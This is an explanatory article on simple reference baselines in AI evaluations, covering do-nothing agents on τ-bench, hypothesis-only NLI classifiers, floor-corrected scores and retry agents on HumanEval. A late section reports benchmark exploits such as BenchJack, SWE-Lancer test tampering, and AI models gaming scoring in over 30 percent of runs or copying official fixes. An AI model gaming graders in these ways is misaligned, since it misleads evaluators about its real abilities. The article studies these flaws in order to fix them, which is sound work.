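# Simple reference baselines in AI capability and safety evaluations

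## What a simple reference baseline is

In an AI evaluation, evaluators give an AI system tasks, score the results and draw a conclusion about what the system can do or how it behaves. Developers use evaluations to compare models and to judge whether a model is safe to release. A simple reference baseline is a transparent, easy-to-produce result that evaluators report beside the score of a complicated evaluation, so that readers can judge how much that score shows. It may be the score of a program that does nothing, the score from one plain prompt, the same model's result on an easy task, or the result of people who did the work without the AI.

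Many evaluations are benchmarks. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) defines a benchmark as a combination of test data and performance metrics that researchers share to compare models. The word comes from land surveying, where a bench mark was a groove in a surface from which surveyors measured heights. In AI, it now means the test data and metrics together, often without a fixed point to measure from.

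*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models and broke each one down into a phenomenon, a task and a metric. In GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer word problems, and the metric is whether the answer exactly matches the reference answer.

### Why a bare score is hard to interpret

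Anyone can check a GSM8K answer at a glance, but not the score of a complex evaluation, which involves many steps, tools, simulated environments or human participants. The model usually runs inside a harness (or scaffold), the program that gives it tools, memory and instructions. NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, excluded tests of agents from its best-practice document because they raise further questions about agent reliability, scaffold design and the configuration of the sandbox (the closed-off computer environment where the agent acts). Changing any of these can affect the score even if the model stays the same.

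A reader can't judge a model's score without knowing what a simple method, such as guessing, would score on the same test. A score of 60 percent is poor on a true-or-false test, where guessing gets about 50, but respectable on an exam with ten options per question, where guessing gets about 10. On one part of τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service, an agent that does nothing scores 38 percent, which few people would predict from reading the tasks.

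A test score can overstate or understate a system's ability. If a system can score well without having the ability, the test lacks construct validity, meaning that it does not measure the property its makers claim it measures. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains that a capability is a "construct", a term from social science, because nobody can measure it directly, as they can a person's height. The classical check is whether several tests of an ability such as mathematical reasoning agree about which models are good at it (convergent validity), and whether their scores can be distinguished from scores on tests of other things (discriminant validity). That check needs many models and many tests. A baseline is a much cruder check, but it takes much less work, often only a single run.

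The opposite error is a low score from a system that has the ability. Elicitation is the effort to bring out a model's best performance, for instance with better prompts or more attempts. Bean and colleagues cite an evaluation by Phuong and colleagues, who repeated their trials and found that the highest scores came from answers the models rarely produced. The models could do the tasks but were unlikely to succeed on any given try, so an evaluator who allowed one attempt per task would probably have reported that the models lacked the ability.

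Many benchmark papers omit information that would help readers avoid either error. Of the papers Bean and colleagues reviewed, 53.4 percent presented evidence for their benchmark's construct validity, 32.4 percent included a comparison with a human baseline, and only 16.0 percent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests. The sample came from leading academic conferences up to 2024, so the figures may not hold for benchmarks that AI companies release without peer review.

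### Four kinds of baseline

A *trivial agent* is a program without the ability under test. It does nothing, answers at random or always gives the same answer, and its score is the floor of the test. Evaluators run one to find out whether a system could have got its score without the ability. In some benchmarks, for example, a system has to identify which step caused an agent's failure from the record of the run. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports that only 11.1 percent of failures on τ-bench have a decisive step that can be confirmed by replaying the run. For the rest, the "correct" answer is a convention. Where few failures have a real decisive step, the labelled step is nearly always where the agent gave up, so a rule that always answers "the last step" is nearly always right. When the researchers scored only the failures with a confirmed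 step, the accuracy of such positional rules fell to near chance.

A *simple method* is an easily described and easy-to-run way of really doing the task, such as one prompt, repeated attempts or a linear classifier (a formula that sorts inputs into categories using a weighted sum of their features). Comparing a more elaborate system with a simple method shows whether the added complexity helps. According to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), a 1987 speech benchmark run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, showed that the most advanced AI of the day could not beat "dumb" statistical approaches. That result cast doubt on the elaborate systems but not on the benchmark, whereas a win for a trivial agent, such as the last-step rule, casts doubt on the benchmark itself.

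The third comparison, the *companion task*, is an easy task given to the same model in the hope that the result predicts performance on the hard one. Bean and colleagues recommend a similar approach. When a benchmark incidentally requires world knowledge or a strict answer format, they advise evaluators to test that requirement separately, because 21.1 percent of the benchmarks in their review demand formats that can be difficult in themselves. The separate test helps explain failures on the benchmark, since a model that fails because it cannot produce the format has not shown that it cannot reason. Using the easy task to predict the hard result is harder to justify, because a model that succeeds on an easy part may still be unable to combine the parts, and failure on it may only mean that the evaluators elicited the model's abilities badly.

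The last is the *reference condition*, the same task done without the AI system, for example by people with only internet access. Subtracting its result from the result with AI gives an estimate of what the AI adds. This estimate is only as good as the match between the two conditions, since any difference in time limits or participants' skill also affects the result. An ordinary human baseline compares the model's score with a human score, but doesn't show how much better those people would have done with the model.

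All these comparisons also depend on how well the evaluators run the baseline. A carelessly written prompt makes the baseline weak, so an elaborate system looks good beside it. In 2021, Liao and colleagues listed comparison with inadequate baselines among the common failures, as Eriksson and colleagues note in their survey of about 100 critiques of benchmarking.

### Correcting a score for its floor

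Once evaluators know the floor, they can express a score as the share of the available distance that the system covered:

S = (x − b) / (m − b)

Here x is the score, b is the floor and m is the maximum. On a test with four options per question, guessing gives b = 25 percent. A model with x = 60 percent and m = 100 percent has S = 35/75, or about 47 percent. With two options per question, the same 60 percent gives S = 20 percent. A negative S means the system did worse than the trivial agent.

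The formula follows from assuming that the system performs perfectly on a share S of the questions and exactly as well as the trivial agent on the rest. Then x = S·m + (1 − S)·b, and solving for S gives the formula. In the four-option example, the model would know the answer to 47 out of 100 questions and guess on the other 53, getting about 13 of those right, for a total of 60. *The Finley Affair* (Murphy, 1996) recounts that the philosopher C. S. Peirce used the same assumption in 1884 to grade tornado forecasts. Peirce imagined that an infallible forecaster had made some of the predictions and a random one the rest, and he used the infallible forecaster's share as the measure of success.

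Real systems seldom meet these assumptions. A model that can always rule out two of four options and then guesses will score 50 percent, which gives S = 33 percent although it knows no answer outright. The maximum may also be wrong. If errors in the answer key cap the best possible score at 90, a score of 60 gives S = 54 percent instead of 47. Pooling questions with different floors can hide chance-level performance on some of them. If half the questions on a test have two options and half have ten, the average floor is 30. A model that scores 50 on the first half and 70 on the second averages 60, for an overall S of 43 percent, even though it did no better than chance on the two-option questions.

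The correction also magnifies noise, because it divides by a number smaller than one. On a test of 100 questions, sampling error alone gives a score of 60 percent a range of about 50 to 70, and the corresponding S a range of about 34 to 59. *Forecast verification*, a reference site that meteorologists maintain, warns that scores of this form can be unstable in small samples. NIST, the US standards institute, has used data from 22 language models on three AI benchmarks to try out a statistical model that estimates the difficulty of individual questions and the uncertainty of the overall result.

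### Tornado forecasts and one-sentence classifiers

The largest difficulty with S is choosing b, as weather forecasters discovered early. In 1884 J. P. Finley of the US Army Signal Corps published the results of 2,803 forecasts, each stating whether conditions favoured tornadoes in one district during one period. He was right 96.6 percent of the time. Within two months G. K. Gilbert pointed out that someone who always predicted "no tornado" would have been right 98.2 percent of the time, because tornadoes occurred in only 51 of the 2,803 cases.

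S is −86 percent with Gilbert's constant forecast as the floor. Other floors give higher scores. Gilbert proposed subtracting only the successes that a random forecaster would have had, and leaving out the easy "no tornado" successes. *Finley Tornados*, from the Australian weather research centre CAWCR, applies the later Heidke skill score, which corrects for chance over all the forecasts.

| Measure of Finley's forecasts | What it corrects for | Result |
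|---|---|---|
| Percentage correct | nothing | 96.6% |
| S with a constant forecast as the floor | always predicting "no tornado" | −86% |
| Gilbert's ratio of success | chance, ignoring correct "no tornado" calls | 22% |
| Heidke skill score | chance, over all forecasts | 36% |
| Peirce's measure | a random forecaster mixed with an infallible one | 52% |

Every figure in the table comes from the same forecasts and the same tornadoes.

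This is why meteorologists distinguish accuracy, which is agreement with what happened, from skill, which is accuracy relative to a reference forecast. *Forecast verification* explains that a forecast may be more accurate simply because the weather was easier to forecast. The usual references are climatology (the long-term average for the place and season) and persistence (a forecast that nothing will change from the latest observation). *Forecast verification* adds that random chance is usually not the best choice. *Climatology, persistence, and their linear combination as standards of reference* shows that the best weighted mixture of the two usual references is more accurate than either alone, so forecasts measured against it get lower skill scores. A published skill score therefore depends on how hard the evaluator looked for a good naive forecast.

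Language researchers had a similar surprise in 2018. In natural language inference, a program reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the hypothesis follows from the premise, contradicts it or does neither. The Stanford dataset for this task, SNLI, has about 550,000 pairs. To build it, crowd workers took photo captions as premises and wrote one hypothesis of each type for each caption. In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) trained a classifier on the hypotheses alone. The right label depends on how the two sentences relate, so a classifier that reads only one should do no better than always choosing the most common label, which gets 34 percent on SNLI. Their classifier got 69 percent. It beat the most-common-label rule on six of the ten datasets they tried, and on one of those six it also beat the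 best published result, 86.6 percent to 80.6.

Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues independently found the same effect in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018). An off-the-shelf text classifier reached 67 percent accuracy on SNLI, and they traced this to the habits of the crowd workers. Workers who had to write a contradiction often used a negation, so words such as "nobody" and "never" helped predict the label. For an entailment, a sentence that had to follow from the caption, they replaced a specific word with a general one, such as "dog" with "animal". The instructions may have encouraged this, because their worked example turned two dogs running through a field into animals outdoors, and "animal" and "outdoors" were among the words most strongly associated with the entailment label.

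Such classifiers are called partial-input baselines. Although they are trained, and some are fairly sophisticated, they count as trivial agents because they read only one of the two sentences and so cannot compare them. Their scores are a better floor than the score from always guessing the most common label. The strongest model that Gururangan and colleagues examined scored 86.5 percent on SNLI. This gives S = 79 percent when measured from the most-common-label floor of 34.3 percent, but S = 59 percent from the one-sentence floor of 67 percent.

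### Exposing a test and replacing one

People often confuse the claim that a baseline can reveal a bad test with the claim that it can replace a good one.

The first is logically sound because it needs only one counterexample. If a program that cannot have the ability gets a high score, then a high score is not sufficient evidence of the ability. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) points out that a successful partial-input baseline shows that a cue exists, but not whether other models use it. Gururangan and colleagues split the test set into easy pairs, which their one-sentence classifier got right, and hard pairs, which it got wrong. The strongest model scored 93.4 percent on the easy pairs and 72.7 percent on the hard ones, and they inferred that such models rely heavily on the shortcut. The drop is consistent with that inference, but pairs without a giveaway word may also be harder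 for any reader, and 72.7 percent is far too high for a model that used only the shortcut.

A direct way to test whether a model relies on a cue is to change the cue and see whether the answer changes. *Auditing Failure Attribution* applies this test to models that judge failed agent runs. The researchers edit the record of a run to move a suspected cue while leaving the error in place, so any change in the verdict must come from the cue. For sentence pairs, *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) describes a proposal by Srikanth and Rudinger to use altered examples in a similar way.

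The second claim is much weaker, partly because a low baseline score does not show that a test is sound. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) showed this in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* by building absurd datasets that pass the check. They made three copies of each SNLI pair, gave each copy a different one of the three labels, and replaced its premise with that label. A classifier that reads only the hypothesis cannot beat chance, because each hypothesis appears with all three labels, but a classifier that reads both sentences can get every answer right by copying the premise. In a second version, they split the giveaway into two code words, one in each sentence, so a classifier had to read both sentences to find it.

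The same thing happens in real data. Feng and colleagues gave a hypothesis-only classifier one extra word, the last noun of the premise, and its accuracy on SNLI rose from 70.1 to 74.6 percent, so it solved 15 percent of the pairs that had counted as hard. In one of these pairs, the classifier saw only the word "camera" and a sentence about a crying boy. It correctly answered "contradiction", apparently because the captions in the most similar training examples ended in "camera" and described children smiling at it.

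Dataset builders run into trouble when they treat the baseline as the standard to meet. SWAG is a multiple-choice dataset whose wrong answers were chosen to defeat a set of partial-input and heuristic classifiers. BERT, a much stronger language model that read the full input, then solved it easily. Feng and colleagues conclude that this procedure can produce tests just hard enough to defeat the baselines.

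A baseline can substitute for a full evaluation only if its scores rise and fall with the ability in question across many systems. Showing this takes the same evidence of convergence that any new test needs, and a baseline doesn't provide that evidence just by being simple and inexpensive. Finley's critics had an excellent baseline, but it couldn't replace his tornado forecasts. Always predicting "no tornado" scored higher than Finley did but would have missed all 51 tornadoes, whereas he caught 28 of them, with 72 false alarms.

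## τ-bench: an agent that does nothing scores 38 percent

Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) introduced τ-bench (read "tau-bench") to test whether AI agents can serve customers while following a company's rules. Doing nothing scores well because in many of the tasks the right outcome is that nothing changes, much as always predicting "no tornado" scored well because tornadoes were rare.

### How τ-bench grades a conversation

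The benchmark has 115 tasks that simulate customer service at an online shop and 50 that simulate it at an airline. In each task, a language model plays the customer from a written brief that the agent cannot see. The agent has the company's policy in its instructions and tools for looking up or changing database entries, such as orders or flight reservations. The agent and the customer exchange messages until the customer ends the conversation, and a program then grades the result.

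In one retail task the customer, Mei Davis, wants to return a water bottle and to exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can do only one of the two, she wants whichever saves her more, and she wants to know both amounts. The agent passes if returning the bottle is its only change to the database and its messages contain 54.04 and 41.64.

The reward for a task is

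r = r_action × r_output

where both factors are 0 or 1. The first is 1 if the final database is identical to the one that the benchmark's makers worked out in advance. The second is 1 if the agent's messages contain every required piece of text. Yao and colleagues revised each customer's brief after trial runs until they were confident that only one final database could be correct. Grading is therefore fast and repeatable, since nobody has to read the conversation and judge it. They acknowledged that r = 1 might not be sufficient for success. An agent could, for example, make the right change without first asking the customer to confirm it, which breaks the policy but leaves the same database.

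Some customers ask for something that the policy forbids, such as a refund on a non-refundable ticket. A competent agent looks up the booking and declines, so the database should end unchanged. If the task also has no required text, r_output is 1 whatever the agent writes. An agent that never replies then gets r = 1 × 1 = 1, the same as one that checked the booking and explained the refusal.

### Two trivial agents

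*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) measured how much this matters with two trivial agents. One stopped immediately. The other output all the data it could, because the required text in a few tasks is as short as "4", which a printout of the whole database is bound to contain.

| Agent | Airline tasks | Retail tasks |
|---|---|---|
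| Does nothing | 38% | 6.0% |
| Outputs all the data | 40% | 9.6% |
| GPT-4o, as Yao and colleagues measured it in 2024 | 35.2% | 61.2% |

GPT-4o had the highest airline score of the twelve models that Yao and colleagues tested, so all twelve did worse on these tasks than an agent that does nothing. In retail, even the weakest model, at 14.8 percent, beat both trivial agents. They also published each model's average across the two settings. The do-nothing agent would average 22 percent, which is higher than five of the twelve models. A reader who saw only the averages would not suspect that nearly all of the problem was in the airline tasks.

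The do-nothing agent compares even better on pass^k, the benchmark's measure of reliability, which is the probability that an agent passes a task in all of k independent attempts. Yao and colleagues introduced it because they reasoned that a customer-service agent has to succeed every time. GPT-4o's retail score fell from about 61 percent at k = 1 to under 25 percent at k = 8. The do-nothing agent's score is the same for any k because it behaves identically on every attempt.

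A model can score lower than an agent that does nothing because some of the model's actions are wrong. The do-nothing agent's 38 percent is 19 of the 50 airline tasks, while GPT-4o passed 17.6 on average. If the airline tasks were the same in both studies, then even if all of GPT-4o's passes were among those 19, it still failed an average of at least one task that it could have passed by doing nothing.

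Another experiment in the original paper suggests that GPT-4o did not get its score the way the do-nothing agent did. When Yao and colleagues removed the airline policy from the agent's instructions, GPT-4o fell from 33.2 to 10.8 percent, which means that its score depended on knowing the rules. Without the policy it passed between five and six tasks, so it must have failed at least 13 of the 19 that need no action, presumably by granting requests that the policy forbids. GPT-3.5 seems to have made almost no use of the policy, scoring 10.8 percent with it and 9.6 without.

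### Splitting the tasks instead of subtracting the floor

Suppose an agent scores 60 percent on the airline tasks. Of every hundred tasks, 38 are ones that the do-nothing agent passes. If the 60-percent agent passes all of those as well, it has solved only 22 of the other 62, or 35 percent. The floor-corrected score S also comes to 35 percent. But S is 35 percent for every agent with a total of 60, however its passes are distributed:

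| Agent | Passes among the 38 tasks that need no change | Passes among the other 62 | Total | S | Success rate on the other 62 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 38 | 22 | 60 | 35% | 35% |
| B | 19 | 41 | 60 | 35% | 66% |
| C | 0 | 60 | 60 | 35% | 97% |

Agent A rarely does anything wrong but can't handle most requests that call for action. Agent C handles almost all of those requests but also grants every forbidden one. An airline would not want to deploy either agent, for opposite reasons, and neither the raw score nor S distinguishes them.

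S fails here because it depends on the assumption that a system does exactly as well as the trivial agent on whatever it cannot solve. Evaluators have little alternative to such an assumption on a multiple-choice test, since they cannot tell which correct answers were lucky guesses. On τ-bench, they can run the do-nothing agent once to list the tasks it passes, then report separate success rates for those tasks and the rest without making the assumption.

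The tasks on that list remain useful after the split because a failure on one of them usually means that the agent changed something it should not have, although a pass is only weak evidence of ability. GPT-4o's published score of 35.2 percent is compatible with any success rate from 0 to 57 percent on the tasks that require action, so separate scores would have told readers a good deal more about the model.

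Setting aside the 19 tasks leaves only 31 airline tasks, which makes the measured success rate less precise. Sampling error alone puts a range of about 18 to 52 percent around a success rate of 35 percent.

### Task validity and outcome validity

Zhu and colleagues place faults like this one in a general scheme, in which a test of agents is rigorous if it has two properties. *Task validity* means that an agent can succeed at the task if and only if it has the ability being tested. It fails when a shortcut lets an agent without the ability succeed, or when a broken task stops an agent that has it. *Outcome validity* means that the grader reports success if and only if the agent succeeded. It fails when the grader is so lenient that it passes bad work or so rigid that it rejects good work.

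It isn't obvious whether τ-bench lacks task validity or outcome validity, and Zhu and colleagues are inconsistent about it. Their introduction uses the do-nothing agent as its example of a failure of task validity, but their detailed assessment passes τ-bench on all ten checks of task validity and faults it on four of the eight applicable checks of outcome validity. The answer depends on what counts as success when a customer asks for something impossible. The grader wrongly passes an agent that says nothing if success requires telling the customer that the request is not allowed, but if the agent only has to leave the database alone, the grader is right and the task is too easy.

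On the first reading, the remedy is a grader that also checks whether the agent looked up the booking and told the customer the result. On the second, the remedy is to change the task so that the refusal leads to some other action, as in one of Yao and colleagues' own airline examples. The agent there has to refuse to change a basic economy flight and then offer to cancel it and book another, so an agent that did nothing would fail.

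Zhu and colleagues examined ten widely used agent benchmarks with a checklist built on these two ideas. They found task validity problems in seven, outcome validity problems in seven, and reporting weaknesses in all ten. Some of the faults were much larger than τ-bench's. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, an agent could tamper with the tests and score 100 percent without doing any work. KernelBench, a benchmark for writing fast graphics processor code, overstated the share of correct programs by 31 percentage points because its randomly generated test inputs missed many errors. WebArena, a test of using websites, overstated performance by 1.4 to 5.2 percent, partly because an AI judge accepted wrong or empty answers.

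OSWorld, which tests agents on operating a computer's desktop, instead underestimated their performance because websites had changed since its makers wrote the tasks. The changes broke 13 of the 46 problems in its web-browser section and lowered one leading agent's score there by 28 points.

The team also applied the checklist to CVE-Bench, a test of attacks on web applications that some of them had helped to build. In one category of attack, the grader searched a log for a particular command without checking that the command had run, which alone inflated scores by 32.5 percent. The team found another fault because agents passed one kind of attack suspiciously often in trial runs. Checks for tasks that are too easy seem to be less common than checks for tasks that are too hard. Yao and colleagues ran each τ-bench retail task more than 40 times with GPT-4 Turbo and inspected those with few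 or no successes. That procedure finds ambiguous briefs and wrong answer keys, but it would not flag a task that an agent passes by doing nothing.

Zhu and colleagues caution that their findings describe the benchmarks at the time, and that later revisions may give different results. The 38 percent figure comes from one version of the airline tasks, so anyone who uses a revised version should run the do-nothing agent again, which takes little effort.

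The same is true of the benchmark's successors, whose differences from it could raise or lower the trivial agent's score. τ²-bench, as *MUA-RL* (2025) describes it, adds a telecom setting in which the customer can also operate tools, as people do when they call technical support. *τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026) adds customers with realistic emotions and compares its benchmark with eleven others on features such as the number of tools, turns and subject areas. A correct solution takes an average of 3.0 tool calls per task on τ-bench, 3.2 on τ²-bench and 6.5 on τ-Emotion-Bench. The comparison omits the trivial agent's score, which can't be inferred from these averages because a benchmark with a high average may still contain many tasks that require no change.

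### When someone builds the program to beat the grader

The do-nothing agent requires no knowledge of the grader, but the data-dumping agent requires a little, because someone had to notice that the grader searches for short pieces of text. Researchers have gone much further and built programs solely to get a high score.

In 2024, Zheng, Pang and colleagues tested what they called a null model, which gives the same answer to every question, on AlpacaEval 2.0. In this benchmark, a language model judges each answer against one from a reference model. The null model's win rate was 86.5 percent, after a correction for the judge's preference for longer answers, because the researchers had designed its answer to mislead the judge. An ordinary constant answer, such as "I don't know", would presumably lose nearly every comparison.

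*Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes BenchJack, a system built at Berkeley that automates the search for such weaknesses. An AI coding agent studies how a benchmark does its scoring, looks for flaws of eight known types and writes a program to exploit them. To keep the attack realistic, the program must go through the benchmark's official procedure and use only information and actions available to a model taking the test. BenchJack found 219 flaws in ten popular agent benchmarks, and on nine of the ten its programs achieved near-perfect scores without solving a single task.

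Like a trivial agent, these programs lack the ability that the benchmark is supposed to measure. They are often short, and the one for SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software bugs, is nine lines long. But finding those nine lines was most of the work, and a capable AI system did it with full access to the grader's code. A baseline should be simple to find as well as simple to run, since otherwise its score mostly reflects how hard someone searched.

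An exploit's score also doesn't work as a floor. If b is 100 percent, the denominator of S is zero, so S is undefined. If b is the null model's 86.5 percent, every honest system that scored less would have a negative S. A floor helps readers interpret a score on the assumption that the system was trying to do the task, while an exploit shows how much the score could mislead them if it wasn't.

That second possibility is real enough to justify the audits. Wang and colleagues cite METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, which observed that o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet gamed the scoring in more than 30 percent of evaluation runs without anyone telling them to. They also cite a coding model whose makers claimed 81.4 percent on SWE-bench. About a quarter of its correct answers came from copying the official fix out of the project's history. But an exploit shows only that cheating was possible,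 and you have to inspect what a particular model did to find out whether it cheated. So it's better to treat the exploit as a security test of the benchmark than as a baseline to print beside each model's score.

As one would also expect of a security problem, nearly all the known exploits stopped working when Wang and colleagues patched the benchmarks, but BenchJack found new ones when they ran it again. Only four of the patched benchmarks had less than half their original share of exploitable tasks. On those four, further rounds of attack and repair brought the share below 10 percent, and on two of them, WebArena and OSWorld, to zero. Most of the others had deeper faults that a patch could not fix, such as running the agent and the grader in the same environment. Exploits may remain even in WebArena and OSWorld, since the zeros mean only that one automated attacker found no more after three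 rounds.

### A random agent that changed the scoring

Trivial agents are more useful when a benchmark's makers run them early. *CogArena* (Fernandez, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents ten psychology experiments that AI agents complete in a web browser, including tests of memory, risky choice and foraging. The score combines whether the agent finished, how accurate it was, and whether its data show "signatures", which are patterns that people reliably produce in that experiment. The researchers also ran a random agent, which has no language model and picks its keypresses by chance, ten times on every experiment.

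The first of these runs showed that random play passed four of the signatures too easily. One of them, in a repeated prisoner's dilemma (a game in which each player is tempted to betray the other although both do better if they cooperate), gave credit for any cooperation, and a player who presses keys at random will sometimes cooperate. The replacement requires the agent to cooperate more than half the time after its opponent has cooperated. The other three were in a game about combining elements. The researchers dropped one that random play triggered mechanically and raised the thresholds of the other two above the random agent's results. In the final run, the random agent passed each signature in fewer than half of its sessions.

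That first run used version 1.0, already a tagged release, so the floor came after the benchmark's release but before the results in the paper, which all use version 1.3.0. The public leaderboard shows the floor beside every entry.

The floor is still 31.3 points out of 100. The random agent earned about 17 of those points by completing every session, which none of the models did, so its score is harder to compare with theirs. One of the four models in the main study, a Qwen model from Alibaba, averaged 26.4, below the floor, mainly because it often stopped before the experiment was over. In the 41 of its 100 sessions that produced enough data to assess its behaviour, it averaged 48.3, similar to two of the other models.

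The explanation is different in the foraging experiment, where the agent collects rewards from a patch that gradually runs out and has to decide when to move on. The random agent scored 32.6 and the four models scored between 24.9 and 30.2, even without the sessions that had too little data. The models almost never left a patch, so they made the best decision less often than an agent choosing at random. GPT-5.6 Sol, a stronger model that the researchers ran once on each experiment, scored 77.7. This suggests that the scores can separate good foraging from bad, although a single session is weak evidence.

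### What a low floor does not prove

Zhu and colleagues found that a do-nothing agent passes only 4.4 percent of the tasks on WebArena. BenchJack's program passed more than 90 percent without trying to do them. The 4.4 percent floor is accurate and remains a fair reference for an agent that is trying to do the tasks, but it doesn't show that the benchmark is sound.

A low score for the do-nothing agent also doesn't show that the answer key is correct. BIRD is a benchmark in which a system translates plain-English questions into database queries. In Zhu and colleagues' example report on BIRD, the do-nothing agent scores 0 percent, but 11.65 percent of the reference queries in a checked sample are wrong. A system that correctly answers one of those questions may get no credit.

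A trivial agent also cannot detect tasks that have become impossible, such as the broken browser problems in OSWorld, because it would have failed them anyway. Detecting them requires what Zhu and colleagues call an oracle solver, a program that carries out the known correct solution and should score 100 percent. OSWorld had no oracle solver. τ-bench had reference solutions that could serve as one, but running them could only confirm that the tasks were solvable, not reveal that 19 of the airline tasks could be passed by doing nothing.

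## HumanEval and ARC-AGI-3: simple agents beside elaborate ones

Evaluators can check whether an elaborate agent is worth building by comparing it with a simple one that makes a real attempt at the task. In 2024, simple agents did about as well as the best elaborate ones on the coding test HumanEval, and usually cost less. In September 2026, one model scored 62.7 percent on the puzzle games of ARC-AGI-3 with a simple harness and 99.9 percent with a more elaborate one.

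### Three simple agents on HumanEval

HumanEval consists of 164 short programming problems. Each describes a function to write, nearly always with a few example tests, and a separate set of tests checks whether the code is correct. In *AI Agents That Matter*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024) re-ran three agents with some of the highest reported scores on it. All three run the model's code on the example tests and take further steps if it fails. Reflexion has the model write down what went wrong before it tries again. LDB has the same model or another one debug the code. LATS searches a tree of alternative solutions and also has the model write reflections on its failures.

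The researchers compared these with a single attempt by GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, and with three simple agents of their own:

- *Retry* asks GPT-4 for a solution and runs it on the example tests. If the code fails, it sends the same prompt again, for up to five attempts in all.
- *Warming* does the same but raises the temperature, a setting that controls how much randomness goes into the model's output. The temperature is 0 on the first attempt, 0.3 on the second and third, and 0.5 on the last two.
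- *Escalation* starts with a small, cheap model, Llama-3 8B. If its code fails, the prompt goes to GPT-3.5, then to Llama-3 70B and finally to GPT-4.

None of the three tells the model what was wrong with its previous attempt. The results below are averages over five runs.

| Agent | Accuracy | Cost of all 164 problems |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, one attempt | 73.9% | $0.05 |
| GPT-4, one attempt | 89.6% | $1.93 |
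| Escalation | 85.0% | $0.27 |
| Retry (GPT-4) | 92.0% | $2.51 |
| Warming (GPT-4) | 93.2% | $2.45 |
| LDB (GPT-3.5) | 80.2% | $0.63 |
| LDB (GPT-4 writes, GPT-3.5 debugs) | 91.0% | $2.19 |
| LDB (GPT-4) | 93.3% | $6.36 |
| LDB (Reflexion writes, GPT-3.5 debugs) | 88.9% | $4.19 |
| LDB (Reflexion writes, GPT-4 debugs) | 92.9% | $7.26 |
| Reflexion (GPT-4) | 87.8% | $3.90 |
| LATS (GPT-3.5) | 80.4% | $9.49 |
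| LATS (GPT-4) | 88.0% | $134.50 |

The best elaborate agent, LDB with GPT-4 in both roles, beat the warming baseline by 0.1 points, less than one problem, and cost 2.6 times as much. LATS with GPT-4 cost 55 times as much as warming and solved fewer problems. Both LATS and Reflexion scored slightly lower on average than a single plain attempt by the same model. LDB with GPT-3.5 as its debugger cost 26 cents less than warming and scored 2.2 points lower.

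Kapoor and colleagues knew of no paper that had compared its agent with retry, warming or escalation on HumanEval. Many people in the field had credited agents' high scores to planning, reflection and debugging, without evidence that these helped more than a few extra attempts would.

The evidence is weaker for GPT-3.5. LDB and LATS raised its accuracy from 73.9 percent to about 80, but the researchers did not run retry or warming with that model. Escalation scored higher than either for less than half the price of LDB with GPT-3.5, but it can use GPT-4 when the cheaper models fail, so we can't tell from its score whether debugging helps GPT-3.5 more than retrying would.

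Recent models' training data may include HumanEval's problems, so the researchers repeated the comparison with the June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and found much the same pattern. Warming scored 90.6 percent. LDB with GPT-4 scored 91.2 percent at 2.4 times the cost of warming, and LATS with GPT-4 scored 83.5 percent and cost $360. The researchers left open whether reflection and debugging help on harder programming tasks, such as those in SWE-bench.

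### Why more attempts raise scores

Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability p, that attempts are independent, and that a checker recognises a correct answer. The chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is then

1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model has a 30 percent chance of solving a problem on each try (p = 0.3), it has an 83 percent chance of solving it at least once in five independent tries (k = 5).

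The formula is far too optimistic for HumanEval. If GPT-4 had an 89.6 percent chance on every problem, five attempts would solve nearly all of them, but retry solved 92.0 percent. That means it solved less than a quarter of the problems that a single attempt failed to solve. One reason is that the problems differ in difficulty, and more attempts help little with those the model almost never solves. Another is that attempts at temperature 0 are nearly identical. Warming adds randomness to make them differ more, and it solved about a third of the problems that a single attempt failed to solve.

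The checker is also imperfect, because code can pass the example tests and still fail the tests used for scoring. Kapoor and colleagues give this as the reason escalation scored below GPT-4 alone. When a cheap model's wrong answer passes the example tests, it becomes the final answer, and the problem never reaches GPT-4.

Even with a good checker, each further attempt tends to add less. Kapoor and colleagues cite AlphaCode, a system for programming contests, whose accuracy rose from near zero to over 15 percent with 1,000 attempts and to over 30 percent with a million. For *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, Epoch AI did 32 runs of GPT-5 on FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems. The share of problems it solved at least once was levelling off below 50 percent.

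A simple agent that retries needs a way to recognise success. When a task doesn't provide one, evaluators can run the model several times and take the most common answer, which also raises scores on several knowledge and mathematics tests.

### Accuracy against cost

Kapoor and colleagues argue that evaluators should report cost alongside accuracy, even if they only care about finding better designs, because developers can raise an agent's accuracy by paying for more attempts. They plot each agent by its cost and accuracy. An agent is on the *Pareto frontier* if no other agent, or mixture of agents, is both cheaper and more accurate.

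The frontier includes mixtures of agents because a developer can send some problems to one agent and some to another. A single attempt by GPT-4 costs $1.93 and scores 89.6 percent. Sending a random 76 percent of problems to warming and the rest to escalation would cost the same on average and score about 91.2 percent, so GPT-4 alone is not on the frontier.

A *cost-matched comparison* tests which of two agents does better for the same money. Kapoor and colleagues recommend measuring in dollars for a company choosing a product, because that is what it will pay. Researchers who compare models may prefer a measure such as computing power, because prices change. The cost ratios in the HumanEval table should stay fairly stable as prices change, however, since nearly all the cost of warming, LATS and the GPT-4 version of LDB comes from calls to the same model.

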